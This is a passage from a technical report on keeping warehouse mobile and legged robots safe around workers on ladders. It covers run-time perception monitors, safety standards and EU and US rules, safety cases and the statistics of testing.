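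One compromise is to use learned detection to reduce unnecessary slowing and stopping, but only within limits set by simpler sensors. For example, a robot could drive at 0.5 m/s by default and speed up to 1.5 m/s when its detector finds nobody, with the scanner's field lengthening to match. The scanner still protects a person on the floor if the detector misses them. But the low speed may have been the main protection for the worker on the ladder, and they lose it when the detector misses them. In that case, detection is a safety function for the worker, even though it is only a convenience for the person on the floor. Designers therefore have to decide for each hazard what protection a missed detection would remove.

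For now, wheeled robots are safer if learned detection can trigger extra stops and slow them down but can't mute a scanner or raise their speed near work at height. A detector without a safety rating can still help the worker on the ladder, provided the site doesn't rely on it and keeps the barriers. This compromise is less suitable for legged robots, because they may have to start moving aside or sitting down before a person reaches a scanner's 3 m field. Until Agility can show that Digit 5 detects people reliably at that distance, barriers remain the better-supported protection.

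## Can a robot detect that its own perception has become unreliable?

During operation, a robot has no correct labels to compare its detections with, so it can't count its errors. It can still check whether the detections are plausible. For example, if an object's label changes from ladder to shelf and back, at least one of those labels is wrong. A run-time monitor is software that makes such checks while the robot is operating and can slow or stop it when a check fails.

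### A rule for the aisle

A simple monitor for the robot in the aisle could use one rule: if a tracked object near the robot's path changes label twice in a second, the robot slows down and treats the object as a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition that a monitor checks. The table gives those specifications for this rule.

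| To specify | For the robot in the aisle |
|---|---|
| Assumption | an object keeps its class |
| Signal | the detector's label for each track within 1.5 m of the planned path, 10 times a second |
| Threshold | two changes of label within one second |
| Response | brake to 0.5 m/s and leave 1 m of clearance |
| Deadline | start braking at least 2 m before the ladder, or within 2.7 seconds of first seeing it |
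| Authority to end the response | the software after two quiet seconds, or a supervisor if the alarm recurs at the same place |

Suppose the detector alternates between "shelf" and "pallet" for the ladder. A planner that applies the strictest limits for any recent label would continue at full speed, because neither label requires caution. The monitor treats the switching itself as a warning. The second change occurs in the third frame, at 5.70 m, and the robot has slowed to 0.5 m/s by 4.7 m.

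However, a single mislabeled frame triggers the rule, because the label changes twice, to the wrong class and back. If the detector labels 99.9% of frames correctly and its errors are independent, one object that is always near the path causes 36 false alarms an hour. Each alarm delays the robot by about two seconds if it brakes for a second, drives slowly for two and then accelerates. These delays take up 2% of the robot's working time, or 10% with five such objects.

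Requiring four changes would cut false alarms to about one every three and a half hours per object. But for a ladder labelled correctly in three of every four frames, the alarm would come after 0.8 seconds instead of 0.4. The rule also ignores dropout. Counting a missed detection as another label would fix this, but if the detector missed 20% of frames, the alarm would be on about 90% of the time.

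### Objects that vanish and come back

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls rules of this kind model assertions. An assertion is a short function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number, which is 0 if it finds no fault. Two of the paper's assertions, "flicker" and "appear", limit how quickly an object may vanish and return. By default, an object may change between present and absent at most once within a set period.

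The researchers tested these assertions on a detector that was trained on still photographs and used to find vehicles in night-time street video. They checked 50 random alarms from each assertion by hand. The detector had made a real error in 96% of the flicker alarms and 88% of the appear alarms. Because the sample was so small, the true figure for appear alarms could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The researchers did not measure what share of the detector's errors raised an alarm.

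Some of the errors the assertions caught had higher confidence scores than about 94% of all boxes, so a monitor that checked only for low confidence would have missed them. Kang and colleagues also retrained the detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, using corrections that the software generated automatically. The detector's mean average precision rose from 34.4% to 49.9%.

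These checks need frequent images. Kang and colleagues could not check for flicker on a driving data set with only two frames a second, and a robot that skips frames to save energy might have the same problem.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, makes such rules more precise. Dokhanchi and colleagues published a version for detectors, timed quality temporal logic, in 2018. It can refer to every object in a frame, its track number, class and score, and the time between frames. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, describe a tool that checks rules in an extended version of this language while a vehicle drives. One of their rules, in plain words, is:

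for every object in this frame with a score above 0.8 that is not near the edge of the image, the same object was in the previous frame with a score above 0.7

The exception for the edge prevents alarms when objects enter or leave the picture. If a person who scores 0.83 is missed in one frame, the rule is broken in the next frame, when the person is detected again. It isn't broken if they are never detected again, so a robot would also need the reverse rule, that a confidently detected object must still be there in the next frame. Neither rule would help with a ladder that scores around 0.52. A worker who steps out from behind a pallet would break the first rule even though the detector had made no mistake.

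Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping into the street. They reported only computing time, not detection or false alarm rates. Computing time stayed below a thousandth of a second with ten objects in view, so speed is no obstacle on a robot with a tenth of a second between frames.

A newer approach does not use labels. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. Their rules use the distance between the current embedding and the embeddings of reference images. An operator could supply pictures of workers on ladders and require the robot to slow down whenever its view closely resembled one of them.

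In a simulated navigation task with 100 runs, the monitor had to recognise when the vehicle had reached a goal. With a distance threshold chosen for the best balance, it recognised 83% of the true cases, and 13% of its positive results were false. With a more cautious threshold, it recognised 93%, but 21% of its positive results were false. Kapoor and colleagues set the cautious threshold with conformal prediction, which uses recorded examples to limit the rate of misses on new examples of the same kind. By their formula, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 recordings. The limit might not hold for a ladder in a building lit differently from those in the recordings.

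### Checks against motion in the image

Optical flow estimates how far each part of an image has moved since the previous frame. It doesn't require recognising anything, so it can be used to check a detector. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) used it in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* to judge whether a pedestrian missing from the detector's output had really gone.

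The c-flow measure takes the median sideways motion inside the pedestrian's box in the current frame and each of the previous five. A person's image should move smoothly, so c-flow fits a straight line to these values and adds up the deviations from it. It then combines the total with the change in the box's size to give a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 suggests that the detector has probably missed somebody.

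The test used 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse, a collection of street recordings, and a deliberately ordinary detector. For pedestrians within two seconds of a possible collision, a threshold of 0.1 flagged 88% of the misses and at most 1% of the correct detections, while a threshold of 0.3 flagged 94% to 100% of the misses and at most 2% of the correct detections. These figures relied on hand-labelled boxes to locate the missed pedestrians. When the software instead extrapolated the boxes from earlier detections, it still identified about 97% of the misses it had found with the labelled boxes.

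At 10 frames a second, a 1% false-flag rate means an average of one false flag every ten seconds while a person is in view. That would do little harm, because the robot has detected the person and should already be slowing down.

The method needs at least two detections among the previous five frames, so it misses any worker the detector has never found. It may also work poorly for a worker on a ladder straight ahead, whose image hardly moves sideways as the robot approaches. Lyssenko and colleagues examined 35 correct detections with misleadingly low scores, and 12 of them showed distant pedestrians with almost no flow.

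### Disagreement between sensors

If two sensors cover the same spot and only one reports an object, at least one of them is wrong. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues applied this idea to the two lenses of a stereo camera in *Failing to Learn* (2017). Their software shifts each detection from the right image to its expected place in the left one. If the detector found nothing there, a second model, trained on images from a video game, predicts whether the detector missed a car or the mismatch has a harmless cause.

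They report average precision, which summarises the balance between misses found and false alarms over all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. On real street recordings, the second model scored from 0.77 to 0.88 with three different detectors, compared with 0.54 to 0.81 for flagging every mismatch. These scores don't give a detection rate at any one threshold, and they leave out cars that the detector missed in both images. Such misses are likely to be common when the lenses are close together and have nearly the same view.

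Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. Kang and colleagues compared vehicles detected by lidar with those detected by a camera. Of the 50 resulting alarms they checked, 98% were real errors. They did not measure what share of all errors the comparison caught.

The robot in the aisle could compare its safety scanner with its camera and slow down if the scanner measured something in the planned path where the camera software reported free floor. This check could reveal a ladder even if the detector had missed it in every frame. The robot should not treat the opposite disagreement as a camera error, because the scanner will often measure nothing where the camera correctly detects a person or an overhanging load above the scanner's plane.

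### Uncertain outputs and unfamiliar images

A detector's confidence score is a poor measure of danger. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), the lowest score in each control cycle explained 9% of the variation in calculated risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 37%. Higher confidence was associated with higher risk, presumably because close objects are easier to detect. Of the 973 detections, 89 had no usable score. The system kept these and treated them as maximally uncertain, but an object that the detector misses has no score at all.

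Other monitors measure how much a model's output varies when it runs repeatedly on the same input, or how much an image differs from those on which the system is known to work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compares both with several alternatives. The policies are neural networks that turn camera images directly into movements. The next table gives the results for two simulated robots closing a box, including runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes.

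| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the output | 26% | 4% |
| Unfamiliar images, by a general image model | 100% | 32% |
| Consistency of planned actions | 99% | 6% |
| Vision-language model watching video | 77% | 9% |

The unfamiliar-image monitor caught every failure because it raised the alarm in every run with an unfamiliar box, including the 41% in which the robots succeeded. In a warehouse, new packaging or a rearranged shelf could cause the same sort of alarm without affecting how well a robot detects people.

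*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes software that learns readable rules about the conditions that make perception untrustworthy. If a rule listed low light and a wet floor, for example, staff could improve the lighting and dry the floor.

### Monitoring actions instead of labels

The best monitor in the table, which Agia calls STAC, checks the robot's planned actions, not its labels. The policy repeatedly plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. STAC samples many possible plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts differ as distributions:

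total inconsistency = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

Each D is the statistical distance between one set of plans and the next. STAC raises an alarm when their total exceeds a threshold taken from successful runs, usually the value that 95% of them stayed below. STAC compares distributions rather than single plans because there may be two good ways round an obstacle, so two random samples could differ even if the policy was working well.

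In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. An AMR could apply the same test to its planned paths. If the ladder's label kept changing and the path jumped from the left side to the right, the total would grow quickly.

The STAC test is much weaker when a robot fails in a consistent way. It detected only 44% of simulated failures in which the robot made no progress but planned steadily. Adding a vision-language model that watched the video raised detection to 93%, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) points out that STAC can't detect failures that occur only in the environment. For example, if a worker climbs a ladder and the robot doesn't detect them, its plan stays consistent.

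The vision-language model in Agia's tests took 14 seconds on average to answer, far longer than the 2.7 seconds available in the aisle. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports a similar problem on a small mobile robot. Its hazard monitor took 6 to 51 seconds, averaging 20, and its slower warnings typically came after the robot had acted. Even so, 73% of the people surveyed said the monitor helped them feel safer.

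Monitors trained for a particular task can be much faster. *RoboMonitor* (2026) takes about 0.2 seconds per check, or 30 cm of travel at the robot's speed. In 40 real trials of a packing task, it detected 15 of 18 failures and triggered no unnecessary recoveries. These results are encouraging, but 40 trials are too few to rule out unnecessary recoveries in as many as 7% of trials, and packing is very different from driving past people.

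### What a quiet monitor can miss

Checks that look for changing labels can't catch the error if the detector labels the ladder "shelf" in all 40 frames. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) makes the same point about driving models that explain their plans in words. Its monitor compares each explanation with the planned path, so it can't detect an unsafe plan that matches its explanation. In one test set, 5 of the 15 unsafe plans matched their explanations. A check against another type of sensor is more likely to expose a consistent labeling error.

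A filter between the detector and the monitor can hide even an unstable error. Suppose the ladder's label is correct in three of every four frames, and the software reports the most common label from the last five frames. During the approach, the detector's label changes 19 times, but the filtered label never changes. A monitor should therefore use the tracker only to link detections across frames, and take the labels and missed detections directly from the detector.

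Frequent alarms are also a practical problem. In *Drive the Thoughts*, nine of a set of 100 driving plans were unsafe. Even when people judged whether plan and explanation matched, only 27% of the mismatches they found involved an unsafe plan, because many mismatches were harmless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail. These experiments did not test whether staff would switch off a troublesome monitor, but the Washington State accident makes that a reasonable worry.

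### What the robot should do after an alarm

A site can tolerate more false alarms if each one causes less disruption. The rule with two label changes is sensitive enough to be useful, and its false alarms cause little disruption if the robot only slows down. The rule would be unworkable if every alarm summoned a person. Even at one false alarm per robot every three and a half hours, a fleet of 50 robots would produce about 14 calls an hour.

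Slowing down is a suitable response to a weak alarm when the object is still several metres away. At 0.5 m/s the robot can stop within 12.5 cm, and it receives an image every 5 cm of travel instead of every 15 cm. But slowing down is not enough close to a ladder, where a light touch can cause a fall. The robot must also not slow to a speed at which its protective fields switch off.

While the robot slows, its software can replace the doubtful label with "unknown". *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) suggests this option for unreliable visual relations, such as contact between a hand and an object. The planner then has to treat "unknown" as cautiously as "person". By contrast, Uber's software in Tempe treated an object labelled "other" as if it would stay still.

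Stopping is usually the safest response for a wheeled robot if the alarm persists or the object is near. The robot shouldn't block an emergency exit or stop where a forklift could run into it. It should stop about 4 m from the ladder, while the worker is still in view. It shouldn't start moving again just because the alarm stops, since the labels may stop changing once the robot is parked but still be wrong.

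**Looking from another angle** can provide the missing evidence. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) calculates how a robot's expected safety margin grows as it collects observations, correcting for correlation between them. Moving is safe only if the robot goes slowly, stays away from the doubtful object, and uses floor that its safety scanner covers. Backing away from the ladder meets these conditions if the robot has a rear scanner, and it brings more of the worker into view. If another aisle is free, the robot can take that instead.

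Calling a person for help is safe only once the robot has stopped, because people need time to respond. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lists pausing and asking for human help among the responses to a detected failure. It describes its detector as one component of a larger system rather than a guarantee. A remote operator who sees only the robot's own images may make the same mistake as the detector. Before the robot moves again, the operator needs a view from a second camera, or someone has to walk to the aisle.

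The monitor can also crash or receive old images, so the robot should treat a missing or late message from it as an alarm, as it already does when it loses the safety scanner's signal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that local protection must keep working when a central monitor or remote service fails. A robot that loses its network connection in front of the ladder must still stop by itself.

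## What evidence is needed before such a robot works beside people?

A monitor can catch some failures while a robot is working, but an employer has to decide beforehand whether to let the robot work near people. Standards and laws settle part of that decision by setting a reliability grade for the stop and describing objects to test it with, but those objects don't include a person on a ladder. The employer and the manufacturer have to cover what the standards leave out with their own tests and a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a stated use.

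### Standards for driverless trucks

The main international standard, ISO 3691-4, is still in its second edition, published in June 2023. ISO defines the truck's path, where it must detect people, as the area swept by the truck and its load. By that definition, a worker whose legs are level with a wide load is arguably in the path, but the test objects stay close to the floor.

The test pieces are two cylinders, one 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long that lies across the path, and one 70 mm in diameter that stands 400 mm high. In *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*, Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015) describe the same sizes in the American standard B56.5 and in EN 1525, the European standard that ISO 3691-4 replaced. Neither standard explains what the cylinders represent, but the three researchers assume that the larger one stands for a torso or thigh and the smaller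 one for a lower leg. Because the larger cylinder rises only 200 mm above the floor, a scanner has to be mounted at or below that height to detect it. This is one reason the scanner plane passes beneath the worker on the ladder.

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Set of Objects used with A-UGVs* (2022) adds everyday objects, which ASTM chose after surveying makers, users and researchers. One is an unoccupied stepladder, 183 cm high and 55 cm wide. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report that the B56.5 committee has considered adding a human-shaped test piece, but the only B56.5 test pieces in ASTM's 2022 guide are the two cylinders and a polished metal plate.

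The required reliability comes from ISO 13849-1, and ISO 3691-4 cites the 2023 edition of that standard. Detecting people requires performance level d (PL d), which covers rates of at least one dangerous failure per ten million hours but less than one per million hours. Designers calculate the rate from the parts' failure rates, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the number of separate channels.

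A failure rate can be calculated from a list of parts when the failures come from parts that wear out or break, such as a relay or a laser diode. This doesn't work for a detector that misses a ladder while all its parts are working, because its failure rate depends on how often the robot meets such scenes.

In the United States, the R15.08 standards divide responsibility among three parties. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists Part 1 (2020) for manufacturers, Part 2 (2023) for those who adapt robots to a site, and Part 3 (2026) for the employers who use them. Part 1 was reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes. A3 (2026), the automation association that publishes the series, released Part 3 in April and emphasises risk assessment and managing changes to both the robots and the building.

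### Standards for arms, balancing robots and AI

Neither the rules for robot arms nor the rules for vehicles fully cover a mobile robot with an arm. The scope of ISO 10218-2, the standard for integrating industrial robots, excludes mobility when an arm is mounted on a driverless truck or mobile platform (ISO, 2025). According to ANSI, the American version, R15.06-2025, follows the ISO standard. The employer therefore has to assess the arm and the vehicle under separate standards, then assess how they affect each other.

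ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively because existing standards don't fully cover them. According to ISO's proposal, ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard was at the committee draft stage in June 2026. A later part will deal with integrating these robots into a workplace, according to ISO's *Robotics*. The German standards body DIN lists a European version that began in January 2026. A separate ISO working draft covers other industrial mobile robots but excludes balancing robots and the trucks covered by ISO 3691-4.

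Guidance on AI in safety functions is also incomplete. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The robot in the aisle falls under the second use as long as only its scanner is safety-rated. It would fall under the first if it relied on its detector to stop for the worker.

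TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't set requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

### Machinery and AI law in the European Union

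The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. Under the regulation, an independent assessor, called a notified body, must assess some products. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

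It is less clear whether this covers a detector that stops learning before it goes on sale. "Self-evolving" could mean only systems that keep changing in use, or it could include any safety function whose behaviour comes from training. Either way, a frozen detector may never have learned to recognise a worker on a ladder, so a manufacturer has good reason to seek independent assessment.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so the detailed requirements for high-risk AI will come through machinery law instead of being a second set of technical requirements under the Act. The European Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation and make them apply by 2 August 2028. According to a summary published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, they must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management,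 data, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

This leaves a gap of up to 18 months. A robot sold in February 2027 must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but the new AI requirements may not exist yet. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply, once these are available.

The change also makes a manufacturer's description of its detector more important. Under a recital in the European Union text, an AI system fulfils a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation don't count. A manufacturer could therefore present a detector as a way to avoid needless slowing. But if a missed detection could make the worker on the ladder fall, the site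 needs evidence for a safety function, however the manufacturer describes the detector.

### What American employers must do

OSHA has no standard specifically for mobile robots, but the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If a robot's manual warns about people on ladders, the employer would find it hard to argue that the hazard was not recognised.

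OSHA's more specific ladder rule, 29 CFR 1910.23, applies where other activities or traffic could displace a ladder, as in a passageway or driveway. The employer must either secure the ladder or guard it with a temporary barricade, such as traffic cones or caution tape. Tape would satisfy the rule's wording, but near robots the barrier must also cross the plane the robot's scanner sweeps.

After an accident, employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye within 24 hours. They have no general duty to report a near miss.

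### Building the safety case

The University of York has published two methods for building such safety cases. SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole machine and its surroundings. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned component, here the detector. Both start from what could hurt somebody and use that to set requirements for each part.

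The next table outlines a case for the robot in the aisle, following the main steps in SACE.

| Step | Decision for this robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | one building, level floor, listed ladder types, aisle lights on, at most 1.5 m/s | site survey, measured light levels |
| Hazard | the robot or its load touches a ladder with a worker on it | risk assessment with the people who use the ladders |
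| Safe behaviour | stop 4 m away and wait, or take another aisle | braking tests with the heaviest load |
| Detector requirements | limits on misses and label changes during an approach | recorded and staged approaches |
| Hazardous failures | stop if images or monitor messages are late or missing | tests with deliberate faults |
| Outside the context | slow to 0.5 m/s and call for help if the lights fail | tests in the dark |

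The restriction to "listed ladder types" is the weak point, because a contractor may bring a ladder that nobody has tested, and the robot can't detect that it is outside its permitted conditions. The site has to control which ladders come in, for example by lending contractors a tested one.

Charles Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases in his 2009 report for the official British review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people in 2006. He found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and so missed the danger. A robot supplier that has already promised a delivery date could make the same mistake. One remedy is to pay somebody outside the project to look for reasons why the robot would hit the ladder, and to publish their objections and the answers in the safety case.

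### Requirements on a sequence of frames

Stopping 4 m from the ladder limits how long the detector has to work. If the robot's software and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, the robot needs about 1.28 m to stop, so it must decide to stop by 5.28 m from the ladder. The camera delivers five frames before that point, at distances from 6 m to 5.40 m.

A late decision can still leave the robot room to stop. If it decides by frame 25, at 2.40 m, it can stop just over 1 m away without relying on the safety scanner. The requirements can distinguish late decisions like this one from those that leave too little room.

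| Requirement for each approach | Reason |
|---|---|
| report a person or ladder in at least three of the first five frames | the robot can stop 4 m away, with the worker still partly in view |
| failing that, do so in three of five successive frames by frame 25 | the robot can stop 1 m away |
| then miss the object in no more than two frames in a row until the robot stops | the tracker can bridge short gaps |
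| never switch to a label that permits more speed or less clearance | the robot doesn't cancel its braking |
| place the object within 25 cm of its true position | a planned clearance of 1 m stays above 75 cm |

These limits are examples, and a robot that is faster or has weaker brakes would need different ones. A limit on accuracy per frame could not replace them, because a detector that misses only frames 1 to 4 finds the ladder in 90% of frames, but too late for the robot to stop 4 m away.

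The requirement on labels concerns their effect, not their accuracy, so a switch from "ladder" to "person" passes if the robot treats both alike.

### Data for training and testing

The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For this robot, relevant data come from a low, moving camera in a warehouse. A complete set includes workers on every permitted ladder step, seen from all sides and partly hidden. Accurate labels mark a person even when only the shins are visible. Balance matters because a robot that only films its normal working day will collect far more images of pallets than of ladders.

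The developers should separate training and test data by day and location. If they shuffle individual frames instead, the detector may train on frame 12 of an approach and be tested on frame 13, which is almost the same picture. The test score would then be weak evidence of how well the detector works in a new aisle. Because frames from the same approach are so similar, 2,000 recorded approaches containing 80,000 frames provide no more than 2,000 separate pieces of evidence.

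AMLAS also calls for verification data that the development team has not used. An employer can help by recording approaches in its own building and withholding some of the recordings from the supplier until the final test.

### A site test with an occupied ladder

A dummy should take the worker's place, because the test is meant to find out whether the robot fails. It should be as tall as an adult, wear the site's normal workwear and have joints that let it reach towards a shelf. ASTM's stepladder makes the test repeatable, but the test should also include the site's own ladders. A 1.75 m dummy standing on the third step of ASTM's ladder, 91.5 cm up, has the top of its head at 2.67 m, which is just inside the top of the robot's picture at a distance of 6 m.

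The robot should run its production software and carry its heaviest permitted load, with its safety scanner on. If the scanner has to stop the robot, the run counts as a failure of the detector and as evidence about how the scanner performs. The testers should tie the ladder down, keep everyone out of the aisle and hold a remote emergency stop.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Step the dummy stands on | first, second, third |
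| View of the ladder | front, back, side, diagonal |
| Position in the aisle | left, centre, right |
| Lighting | normal, half the lamps off, sunlight from a dock door |
| Background | full racks, empty racks, wrapped pallets |
| Ladder material | aluminium, fibreglass |
| Approach | straight, just after a turn |

These settings give 1,296 combinations. About 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings, such as a side view with half the lamps off. The testers could run each of these three times, to see whether results change between repeats, then run another 240 chosen at random once each. At three minutes each, the 300 approaches take 15 hours, or two nights.

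Each approach passes or fails as a whole. The testers compare the robot's log with footage from a separate camera and marks on the floor, because the log can't show a person the robot never detected. After the robot stops, they leave it there for ten minutes to check that it doesn't lose track of the dummy and drive on. They should also run perhaps 100 approaches with no ladder and count the needless stops, since a robot that stops everywhere would pass every other part of the test.

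The robot needs a different test for a person stepping off the ladder, because their foot may come down too close for it to stop. The AI Standards Hub's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) measures how much kinetic energy a vehicle loses when an object appears inside its stopping distance. If a dummy's foot enters the scanner plane 1 m ahead of the robot, and the scanner and controller together take 0.17 seconds to react, the robot hits it at about 0.87 m/s, having lost about two-thirds of its kinetic energy. Partial braking improves the score, but even the remaining third could cause a worker with one foot still on a step to fall.

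A dummy may be easier or harder for the detector to recognise than a real person. To check, the testers can park the robot behind a barrier, photograph volunteers on the same ladder and compare the detection rates for the volunteers and the dummy.

If all 300 approaches pass, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the robot would fail fewer than 1% of approaches like these. With one failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Three hundred approaches are enough to reject a bad robot, but a robot that fails one approach in 150 would still have about a 13% chance of passing them all.

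### Why road hours alone take years

The hardest figure to demonstrate is the PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, so

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

If λ is one failure per million hours, the fleet needs to run for about 3 million hours without a failure. A hundred robots that each run 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, accumulate 480,000 hours a year, so this would take about 6.25 years. Each failure during that time increases the number of hours required.

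| Dangerous failures observed | Hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 6.25 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 9.9 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 13.1 years |

The same fleet would have to run for 78 years to show a rate as low as the scanner's stated 8 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. Agility Robotics has logged 65,000 hours. Even if its robots had spent all of them beside people without a failure, that would show at best a rate below one failure in about 21,700 hours.

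The calculation is also optimistic. It assumes that the software and the building stay the same throughout, and that somebody notices every dangerous failure, which is unlikely if nobody gets hurt. If the fleet recorded only half of these failures, it would need 6 million hours without a recorded failure.

### Testing the encounters that matter

Most of the three million hours of driving provide no evidence about ladders. If each robot meets an occupied ladder once every 200 hours, those hours include 15,000 encounters. Testers could stage 15,000 approaches instead, which would take ten robots 50 hours at two minutes per approach.

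If all of them passed, the site could claim fewer than one missed approach in 5,000, or fewer than one per million robot-hours. That comparison treats every miss as a dangerous failure, although the scanner would stop the robot in many cases. The comparison also depends on the figure of 200 hours. If maintenance work doubled the number of ladders, the rate of misses would double without any change in the robot.

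Repetition is a bigger problem because errors in similar scenes are correlated, so 300 runs in each of 50 set-ups don't amount to 15,000 independent tests. If the set-up alone decided whether the robot failed, the site would have only 50 results. Even with no failures, that would only be enough to show a failure rate below about 6%. Gathering enough evidence therefore takes more work in varying the set-ups than in driving the robot.

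Simulation can supply variety cheaply. It can place thousands of different workers, ladders and racks in front of the detector overnight, and it is a good way to find faults. It is much less useful for proving that faults are rare, because the rate of real failures can be as high as

rate of simulated failures + rate of real failures that the simulation misses

To estimate the second term, testers have to run the same approaches in the building and in the simulator. If 200 paired runs produced no real failure that the simulator had missed, the term could still be as high as 1.5%. Running a million simulated approaches without a failure would not lower that limit. Lowering it to one in 5,000 would take 15,000 real approaches, as many as simulation was meant to replace.

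### Testing components separately

An employer can save a great deal of work by relying on tests of individual parts instead of repeating every test on the complete robot, provided that each part is tested in the way the robot will use it. For example, the manufacturer can measure the brakes on a test track, take the scanner's failure rate from its certificate and combine these with results for the detector.

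Norcross and colleagues show how that condition can fail. They tested a flexible plastic bumper on a robot arm and on an automated guided vehicle. In frontal impacts, the forces stayed well below the limits in the standards. But pushing on the side of the bumper near the vehicle's body didn't trigger its switch within the load limits of their equipment. A certificate based only on frontal tests would have been correct but of little use to someone on a ladder beside a turning robot.

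The researchers also found an error in their apparatus. Friction in the slides that held the test cylinder absorbed some of the force, so the sensor gave false readings until they redesigned the apparatus with two sensors. An employer reading a supplier's test report should therefore look for the calibration records as well as the results.

### Independent channels and shared failures

Two sensors together can achieve a lower failure rate than tests could demonstrate for either one alone. If a camera and a 3D sensor each miss one in 1,000 occupied ladders, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same ladder once in a million approaches. Testers could support each sensor's one-in-1,000 rate with 3,000 approaches.

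The objection is that both sensors may fail for the same reason. Engineers often describe this with a number β, the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other. For small failure probabilities p,

probability that both fail ≈ β × p + p²

With β at 5%, the two sensors together miss about one ladder in 19,600. That is far worse than one in a million but better than the required one in 5,000. With β at 20%, they miss about one in 5,000, which leaves no margin. The argument for using two sensors therefore depends almost entirely on β.

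Experience with software is a reason for caution about assuming that two detectors will fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, written separately by students, on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, partly because some inputs were difficult. A ladder in front of a shiny rack may be difficult for any optical sensor, and two detectors trained on the same images may miss the same objects.

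β can't be estimated from successful tests, because they contain no failures to compare. Testers have to make the scenes hard enough for each channel to fail often. If a camera misses 50 of 500 difficult approaches and a 3D sensor misses 40, independent failures would coincide about four times. If they coincide 20 times, the channels share a weakness. This test won't give an exact β for ordinary conditions, but it shows whether a claim of independence is believable. The safety scanner isn't a second channel for the worker, because it can detect only the ladder.

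### What barriers contribute

The cheapest independent protection is a barrier. If staff put up barriers for 99% of ladder jobs, a robot would meet an unprotected occupied ladder once in 20,000 hours instead of once in 200. A detector that missed one in 50 of those ladders would then limit missed approaches to one in a million hours. About 150 approaches without a miss would support that miss rate.

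The site also has to show that barriers are in place at 99% of ladder jobs. If supervisors make surprise checks on 300 jobs and find barriers at every one, they can claim this with 95% confidence. Both limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence. Two nights of testing and a few months of inspections could therefore support a target that the fleet would need more than six years of driving to demonstrate.

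This doesn't make the detector a PL d safety function, because a procedure that people must follow doesn't count toward one under ISO 13849-1. The calculation is also wrong if missing barriers and missed detections have a common cause. For example, staff may skip the barrier for short jobs in cramped, dim corners, where the detector is also least reliable. The 150 approaches should include many such scenes. If the supervisors find even a few jobs without barriers, the site should fix the procedure first, since that is easier than building a detector that misses only one ladder in 5,000.

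### After a software update

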